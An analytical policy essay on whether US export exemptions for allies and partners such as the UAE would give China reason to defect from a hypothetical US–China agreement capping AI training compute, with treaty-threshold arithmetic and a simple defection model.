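# Whether allied exemptions would give China grounds to defect from AI limits

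## What an AI agreement might limit and what an exemption would be

No international agreement limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have drafted such agreements, usually around a bargain between the United States and China. If the United States let its allies and partners in Europe, Israel and the Gulf build or use computing power that the agreement forbade to others, China might treat this as a reason to stop observing the limits. Whether it would have grounds to do so depends on the terms of the agreement, how the partner escapes the limits, and whether "grounds" means a legal right, a motive or a public excuse.

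### How far US–China talks have gone

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI without agreeing to limit it. They talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A more favorable commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

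The formal dialogue dates from September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI talks just before that month's summit in Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the summit's outcomes a China–US AI Dialogue, for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches Xinhua's list closely, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Trump prefers that term for all AI, whereas "artificial superintelligence" in the treaty literature means machines far more capable than people.

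When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that Trump called them "joint guardrails" and gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His government had tightened restrictions on chip exports to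 China shortly before.

All of this is far from a cap on AI training. The fullest draft of an actual agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. It sketches a possible path of six stages. Secure communication channels between officials come in the second stage, negotiation over limits begins in the third, and the limits take effect in the fourth. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

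### Why proposals limit chips

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The common yardstick for hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the standard 16-bit precision.

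Counting operations is a second-best method. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards may be too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished product. The model is also a file. A government that promised to delete a dangerous one could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. (Barnett helped to write the draft agreement, so the two works are not independent of each other.)

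Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with few makers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. China's own supply chain is growing, but chip production is still concentrated in a few firms. Large installations are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can be detected by its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

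A fixed limit on compute weakens over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Barnett cites estimates of the annual saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the upper end, the limit would become ineffective within a year or two. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

### What the Scher draft would forbid

The central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice and supervision, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The ban is strict enough to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models were above that threshold. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low to leave a margin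 for better algorithms, and they describe their figures as best guesses.

The rule on hardware follows from the rule on training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each state would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. The threshold is based on how long 16 H100s would take to train a model if they ran at half their theoretical speed in a lower-precision format. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the training limit of 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do small experiments but would take years to break the ban. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cross the limit in under three hours, which is why inspectors' access to large sites matters so much.

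An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and each Council member could also veto decisions of the technical body that handles inspections, thresholds and chip transfers. Only the United States and China would have the power to block individual training runs. A run in the supervised range could start in any member country only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it in writing, so a French or Emirati laboratory would need China's approval as well as that of the United States.

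### Four kinds of exemption

An allied exemption is any arrangement, written or merely tolerated, that lets a US ally or partner exceed limits that bind China. It can arise in four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, breaks the agreement.

An agreement's text may itself grant an exemption. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such clause. Its carve-outs cover activities, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, whichever country carries them out, and some could permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP. The provision that comes closest to favouring particular owners gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their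 commentary that this provision could damage the agreement if states came to see it as unfair. But China could veto any carve-out, and no amendment could pass without its consent. Beijing would therefore have to accept any exemption that named Israel, presumably in return for something.

In a different case, an ally joins, breaks the rules and goes unpunished because the United States chooses not to act. Under the draft, a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the consent of both council members. On a natural reading, a formal finding that a state has violated the agreement does too. The United States could therefore protect an ally from either by withholding its vote. China might still learn of the violation through its satellites and spies, or from the technical body, which would have to pass on everything it collected, but it would have no way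 to obtain a formal finding.

A partner may also never join the agreement, in which case hosting a huge data centre would not violate any promise it had made. The draft sets a presumption against selling non-members AI chips or the machines that make chips, and it obliges members at least not to impede reasonable measures against dangerous development outside the agreement. If American firms kept supplying a non-member without approval, the United States would be in breach. Chips that arrived before the agreement took effect are harder to deal with, and Barnett warns that governments may stockpile them if they see a prohibition coming. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

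Finally, American-owned compute abroad might go uncounted. Suppose a US cloud company owns a data centre in the Gulf and its engineers operate it from Seattle. The draft makes each member responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction" but does not define jurisdiction. If the host country has joined, it must declare the site. If it has not, the draft is unclear. The ban on oversized training runs would arguably still apply to the company because it is American, but there might be no one with a duty to register its chips. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem for forbidden research and worded that prohibition to cover a firm in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, but the rules on clusters have no equivalent wording. The case is less unusual than it sounds, given that Washington wrote a rule for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

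### Three meanings of "grounds"

A legal ground is a right to stop complying, which China might derive from the agreement or from the general law of treaties. A motive is an interest in stopping, which China would have if its leaders concluded that the country would be safer or stronger outside the limits. A justification is a reason that China gives in public, and its value depends on who accepts it. Under the draft, members could answer forbidden AI development with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, so a state that stopped complying would want as many governments as possible to think it had been provoked.

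Any one of these can exist without the others. For example, if the agreement let the Israeli army keep a cluster of 100 H100s free from inspection, China could complain, with some reason, that the army was exempt from a rule that binds Chinese laboratories, and many governments would sympathise. China would then have a justification for leaving but no motive, because 100 chips would take almost four months of continuous work to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a Chinese exit could release every American laboratory from the same limits.

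If the agreement exempted a Gulf state's data centres by name and China signed it, several years of better algorithms could still turn those data centres into something Beijing fears. China would then have a motive to defect, but no legal ground to stop complying at once, because every site would be within the terms it had accepted. At most, it could give notice under a withdrawal clause and wait for the notice period to end.

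### What defection could look like

Defection means ceasing to observe the limits, and a state can do that by degrees. The mildest form is obstruction. China could bar inspectors from a site, or stop sending the updates to its chip register that the draft requires every 90 days, while keeping all its training runs below the threshold. Other members could then no longer be sure that China was complying. A partial suspension goes further. China would announce that it no longer considered itself bound by one set of duties, perhaps the restrictions on research, until the exempt ally complied with the limits, and would keep observing the rest. It could also exceed the training limit openly and dare the others to respond. Formal withdrawal ends all the obligations, usually after a period of notice.

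A government that defects secretly, by hiding chips and training a forbidden model in a concealed facility, needs only a motive, since it hopes never to have to explain itself. An allied exemption would influence that choice only by making China feel less safe. It could influence open defection in the same way, and also by giving China a legal argument or an explanation that other governments would believe.

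China could also retaliate without defecting. The draft lets inspectors from either country refuse a supervised training run, so China could respond to an exemption for one American partner by refusing runs at the laboratories of the United States and all its other partners.

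## How Washington already treats allied and partner compute

No AI limits are in force yet, so the closest evidence of whether the United States would enforce them against allies and partners is its export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Its decisions show which partners get exceptions and what they offer in return.

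This evidence is imperfect because export controls are unilateral. Washington can rewrite them at will, and they restrict what other countries buy while American companies build freely at home. Because their main purpose is to keep chips from China, they treat a huge data centre in a friendly country as harmless if China cannot use it. An AI agreement would bind the United States too. A partner that exceeded the limits would be overtaking American laboratories bound by them, and a US government that had signed out of fear of superintelligence would have its own reasons to object. Export policy therefore probably overstates how lenient Washington would be. On the other hand, American companies with data centres abroad would gain more from an exemption under the agreement than they do from current exemptions.

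### From country tiers to separate deals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set one export system for the whole world by issuing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination's tier. Eighteen close allies in the top tier could have bought chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes, in the bottom tier, could have bought practically none. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a national allowance of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, and operators there that met American security standards could have qualified for more. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025) summarised the aim as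 giving large clusters to destinations willing to accept safeguards.

The tiers did not follow alliances closely. Poland, a NATO member, ranked below Ireland, which is neutral. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. The other 17 were in the middle tier with Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies would have had to comply, and called its requirements burdensome, according to the risk-analysis company Kharon. It did so by telling officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Covington, but the text stayed on the books until November 2026. Older controls still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

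Two days after the announcement, during Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. It provided for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies building there. In return, the UAE promised to match its projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

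The chips arrived far more slowly than that. In November 2025, the Commerce Department finally licensed G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. Blackwell is the generation after the H100. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts each allotment at enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. Humain had advertised 600,000 chips over three years. For comparison, Ynet's *Trump approves sale of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and UAE* noted that the American company xAI had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis.

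Concern in Congress and the intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with Beijing caused much of the delay. G42 reportedly had ties to the Chinese company Huawei. The licences came with what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that the department also pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before it approved the sales. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

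### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

American export regulations sort countries into lettered groups. The UAE had been in two groups that carry extra restrictions, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, removed it from both and added it to group A:5, whose other members are mostly close American allies.

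For most countries in A:5, that status is enough to buy AI chips without a licence. The UAE got something narrower. The Bureau kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole and waived it for a list of approved buyers. A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, which has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify through this entry.
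- G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, got only a promise that the Bureau would look favourably on licence applications involving it.

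The Bureau divides controlled AI chips into two performance classes, and approved buyers need no licence for either. The upper class includes the processors that companies use to train frontier models. Approved buyers can also get servers containing the chips without a licence, and there is no limit on quantity. Beyond AI, the rule made the government and the eight American companies, but not G42 or Core42, eligible for a licence exception that covers some military, satellite and nuclear-power items.

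The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule on military, economic and export-control grounds. The rule's preamble cites decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and a "key role" for the UAE in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, has invested over $1 trillion in the United States, and has an effective export-control system, with an American control officer stationed in the country. The Bureau's shorter press announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), opens with the defence partnership and Epic Fury. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for military help, while Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also pointed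 to the revenue that American technology companies stood to gain.

### Security conditions and the critics

Some controls still apply after a buyer is approved. Exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, or to supply chips they know will train models for Chinese military intelligence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he considered inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to satisfy earlier licences, and Morgan Lewis expects American officials to treat those systems as a model for other buyers in the region.

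Just Security found the bargain hard to defend. Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres had been conditions of the export licences, so they lapsed once no licence was necessary. The general law did not restrict such use either. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore, in principle, rent chips in Abu Dhabi that they could not buy.

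Washington closed much of this gap four months later. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement can also apply when a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The July rule did not exempt approved Emirati buyers from controls of this type, so G42 should be subject to the new one.

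The complaint that Washington got little in return is harder to answer. Just Security found no new security commitment from the UAE and no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight of it. The investment pledges that the Bureau advertised reaffirmed those from May 2025. The critics wanted new promises, but the official account describes something closer to a reward for help that the UAE had already given.

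Another possible explanation is that Emirati money influenced the decision. According to Just Security, before the November 2025 licences the Emirati national security adviser paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency venture started by relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used the venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. None of this proves that the money affected the decision, and Just Security suggests only that it may have helped.

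### The UAE beside Saudi Arabia, Israel and the European Union

Saudi Arabia's ambitions exceed what its legal position supports, because Humain still needs licences for its chips. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia plans by 84 megawatts, of which 50 were for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the ratio of the 2025 licences, 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, 84 megawatts would support about 29,000 chips. Humain belonged to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund until the state oil company, Aramco, bought a 49% stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), so the Saudi state controls it through both shareholders. Within days, Humain also signed $667 million in financing deals, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals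 to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

For AI chips alone, Israel was already better off than the UAE. The licence requirement applies to countries in group D:4 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6, and Israel is in both D:4 and A:6. An Israeli buyer without a Chinese parent therefore needs no licence and no place on a list. *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (Semafor, 2026) says that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, enjoys the UAE's new status, which is correct for the whole package, including military and space equipment. Israel's known projects are small. In 2025 the Dutch-based cloud company Nebius announced a site with about 4,000 Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was planning a 30-megawatt research data centre of its own.

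Buyers in nearly all EU countries need no licence either, because those countries are in A:5. The middle tier that would have restricted Poland and 16 other EU members never took effect. In 2025 the European Commission planned to support up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips and owned by a partnership of companies and public bodies. Five gigafactories would have as many chips as the UAE's preliminary deal allowed it to import in one year. Some compute in Europe will also have Gulf owners. MGX is a partner in a campus near Paris, planned at 1.4 gigawatts, whose main user will be the French AI company Mistral.

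| | Announced plans | Licence for AI chips | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW; up to 500,000 chips a year | Only for buyers not on the approved list | G42, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators of the first gigawatt; other American cloud companies |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips over three years; 84 MW added in October 2026 | Required | Humain, owned by the sovereign wealth fund and Aramco |
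| Israel | About 4,000 chips at one site and 30 MW at another (2025) | Not required | Nebius and Nvidia |
| European Union | Up to five sites of 100,000 chips (2025); 1.4 GW near Paris | Not required | Public–private partnerships; MGX, Mistral and other investors |

These are plans, and the Gulf's are the least certain. At the ratio used above, the full Abu Dhabi cluster would hold about 1.75 million chips, against the 35,000 that G42 had permission to import before July. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline for more than four months when Just Security published its analysis. In one model from that analysis, a six-month construction delay and modestly higher costs from the war are enough to make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The Gulf states have also bet heavily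 on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that trouble at the company could complicate their plans.

### What earns leniency

Safeguards mattered in 2025, when worries about China delayed the UAE's chips for months and the licences came with strict conditions. But they don't explain the July 2026 decision well, because the Bureau praised protections the UAE already had, announced no new ones, and gave up the licence conditions that had limited Chinese access.

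Strategic services fit the timing better. For more than a year after the May 2025 framework, the UAE had money, cheap energy and a signed deal, but received few chips. Washington dropped the licence requirement for the UAE's government and its main AI company about four months after Iran began hitting Gulf data centres. Washington has also used chips as a diplomatic reward elsewhere. Ynet reported that Kazakhstan signed an agreement for a data centre with Nvidia chips when it joined the Abraham Accords, which normalise relations between Israel and Muslim-majority states. War service cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Iran also attacked Saudi Arabia, which did not get the same treatment.

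Investment alone does not secure an exemption either. Saudi Arabia and the UAE together pledged $2.4 trillion, by Ynet's count, and both got licences in 2025, but only the UAE got an exemption from licensing. The choice of companies that benefit shows commercial interest more clearly. Eight American firms can import chips into the UAE freely, while G42 is under pressure to become American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also favours American companies. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and even Singapore, a long-standing security partner, because the chips might be diverted. But it exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if exporters file reports.

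One exemption for one Gulf state is weak evidence of a general rule, and the policy changes quickly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed policy on some chip sales to China itself. The day after the November restrictions took effect, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported further approvals. Most plausibly, the UAE earned its exemption by helping in the war, commercial interest decided who could use it, and safeguards mainly affected the speed and the conditions.

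Under the preliminary deal of 2025, American companies would have received four-fifths of the chips going to the UAE. If Washington made similar arrangements under AI limits, the exempt data centres would be only partly foreign. Chinese officials would have good reason to count the American companies' chips as American compute, even though they were in the UAE.

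## How much exempt compute would threaten China

The 2025 licences for G42 and Humain each cover 35,000 Blackwell chips. That number makes a cautious test case because both companies plan much larger sites, which could also threaten China if 35,000 chips could.

### A training run on 35,000 chips

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

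Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they reach in practice, which is below 100 per cent because they spend some time waiting for data. Forty per cent is a reasonable assumption for a large run, and slightly more cautious than the 50 per cent that Scher and colleagues use.

Nvidia's specifications give a speed of 36 × 10^15 operations a second, at 16-bit precision, for a server with eight Blackwell chips. That speed requires sparsity, a shortcut in which the chips skip zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Nvidia notes that the speed is half as high without it. Training normally doesn't use sparsity, so the relevant speed is 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

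Together, 35,000 chips perform 35,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.15 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. In 90 days they would perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, or 245 times the limit. Other plausible assumptions give similar answers. The GB300, a version of Blackwell that comes in racks of 72, is about a tenth faster by Nvidia's figures and would need eight hours. Eight-bit arithmetic would double the speed of either chip.

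The same formula gives times for the partners' other projects, if they all used Blackwell chips:

| | Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius site in Israel | 4,000 | 3 days | 320 days |
| G42 or Humain, 2025 licence | 35,000 | 9 hours | 37 days |
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 3 hours | 13 days |
| One year of imports under the UAE's preliminary deal | 500,000 | 37 minutes | 2.6 days |

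The last column matters because 10^26 FLOP is roughly the scale of a frontier model in 2026. Most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released that year used less, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Within a day of the news, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish thought a regulatory threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which 35,000 chips would pass in under four days.

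The word "most" allows for larger models. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. He assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger successor. On those numbers, 35,000 chips would need 110 days to match Fable 5 and about 18 months to match the successor. With 500,000 chips, matching the successor would take 39 days.

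Breaking the limit is therefore much easier than threatening China. The draft would let everyone keep running existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. A partner that spent a month or two on a forbidden training run with 35,000 chips might produce a model comparable to those American companies were already selling. An exempt site would endanger China only if it could go well beyond those models, which would require more chips, more time or better algorithms.

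### What the arithmetic leaves out

Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. At present, about 14,300 Blackwell chips could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Barnett cites a range of annual savings from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low end, 4,800 chips could do equivalent work after one year and 1,600 after two. At the high end, 240 would be enough after one year. The draft's restrictions on research would slow this progress only if they also covered the exempt partner's researchers.

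FLOP are also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, which illustrates how much the later stages can add.

The threat from exempt compute also depends on who uses it. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. A Gulf ministry with 35,000 chips and no such team would get far less from those chips than Anthropic would. The scarcity of researchers is becoming a weaker safeguard because AI systems have begun to do some of the research themselves, which McCandlish expects to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much.

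Chips cannot train a model while they are answering users' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two illustrative budgets for an AI company. The first devotes 66 per cent of compute to research on new capabilities. The second, which represents a deliberate slowdown, devotes 20 per cent to that research and 51 per cent to serving customers. If 35,000 chips followed the slower budget, they would still put about 5 × 10^25 operations into capabilities research every 90 days, or 50 times the limit. The operator could also change the split at short notice, since the same chips can do both jobs. A promise that a data centre exists to serve customers therefore provides little assurance unless someone can check what it is running.

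The identity of the user is the omission that should worry Beijing most. If an American laboratory could run a forbidden project in Abu Dhabi, it would bring its own algorithms, and its engineers could stay in California. Several American laboratories are already on the UAE's list of approved buyers. For China, 35,000 chips open to one of these laboratories could be more dangerous than 100,000 reserved for a European consortium with a weaker research team.

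Such a laboratory would go to the Gulf because the exempt site would be the one place where nobody would stop a large training run. It would not lack chips at home. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, but inspectors would be watching the American chips under the agreement.

### When compliance stops paying

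A simple rule shows how these risks could turn into a motive to defect. China complies while

B − pL ≥ D

where B is the value to China of mutual restraint, p is the chance that exempt compute produces a decisive advance for the other side, L is China's loss if that happens, and D is the value of an open race. Suppose, purely for illustration, that B = 100, L = 300 and D = 40. If p is 0.1, compliance is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and China stays. If p is 0.3, compliance is worth 10, and China does better by racing. The break-even point is (B − D) / L, which here is 60 / 300, or 0.2.

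Nobody knows the real values, and the break-even point is sensitive to them. Doubling L to 600 halves the break-even point to 0.1. If China's leaders believed superintelligence would settle the rivalry permanently, they would set L very high and might find even a 5 per cent risk intolerable.

D is easier to reason about. Defection would leave the exempt chips in place and probably free American laboratories from the limits too. China would then be in an open race against a rival with nine times its compute, which is not an attractive alternative. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, so China would gain a good deal from it. China therefore has reason to put up with some cheating as long as it is behind.

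That could change as Chinese chips improve, because better chips raise D. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, reports that practitioners repeatedly put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. It also mentions projections from the US Congress that China could make chips equivalent to the H200, an improved H100, in 2028. If D rose from 40 to 70 and nothing else changed, the break-even point would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. An exemption that Beijing tolerated in the first year of an agreement could then become a reason to leave in the fourth, even if no chips were added.

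B may also be lower than Western supporters of an agreement assume. Graylin found that Chinese regulators worry mainly about information security and content, and that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to persuade them. If so, Beijing would value the agreement mostly because it restrained a stronger competitor, and exempting that competitor's allies would undermine China's main reason for joining.

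The rule also ignores China's milder options, such as a partial suspension. p is China's own estimate of the risk, which may be well above the true risk if it cannot see inside the exempt sites.

### What inspection does to the risk

Inspection affects the security motive through p. One can split p into three parts:

p = a × s × (1 − d)

Here a is the chance that someone attempts a forbidden project at an exempt site, s is the chance that it would succeed if nobody interfered, and d is the chance that inspectors discover it in time for others to stop it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a = 0.5 and s = 0.6. Without inspection, p is 0.3 and China defects. If inspectors would catch half of all attempts, p falls to 0.15, compliance is worth 55 against 40 for racing, and China stays in the agreement. With these numbers, inspectors need to catch only one attempt in three. The effect in practice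 could be larger, because a laboratory that expects to be caught is less likely to try, which also lowers a.

Larger sites need more frequent inspections. With 35,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 37 days, so inspectors who visited every fortnight would have at least two chances to find it under way, but quarterly visits could miss it. With 500,000 chips, the same run takes 2.6 days, and even weekly visits might miss it. Sites on the scale of the Abu Dhabi plan would need continuous monitoring.

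Monitoring has limits too. Dean and Larsen propose auditing AI companies. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. An operator that could hide 6 per cent of the work of 35,000 chips would have about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations every 90 days. That is 15 times the limit, though accumulating 10^26 would take about 20 months. Audits this accurate could not prove that a site had obeyed the limit, but they could make a decisive breakthrough there much less likely, and p depends on that breakthrough.

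Barnett warns that monitoring can fail even if nobody defeats it, because the suspicion that someone could may be enough to destroy trust. Governments might then demand to see everything the chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch them off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. A Gulf state that had spent billions on a data centre would resist that. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, so an American assurance about an Emirati site would do little to reduce China's estimate of p, while visits by Chinese inspectors would reduce it much more.

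### China's own use of foreign chips

China's own AI companies use data centres abroad, which gives China a reason to oppose the strict policing that the argument so far suggests it would want. According to Graylin and colleagues' account of the Shanghai conference, Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that companies reach through offshore partners. Chinese chips are slower, and adapting models to them takes engineers' time.

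People in the data-centre business described the same pattern to the Chinese magazine Caijing in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, which appeared on the financial site 华尔街见闻. They called it "train abroad, infer at home", meaning that companies rent foreign data centres for training, which needs the best chips, and serve their users from China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on GB300s in Thailand to get around American export controls. But Caijing pointed out that renting was mostly legal at the time. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began to map the practice in August.

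Most of the reported activity is in South-East Asia, not the Gulf, but Europe has also attracted interest. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run its models and also asked about training clusters. China might therefore object to allied exemptions for chips that a Chinese laboratory hopes to rent.

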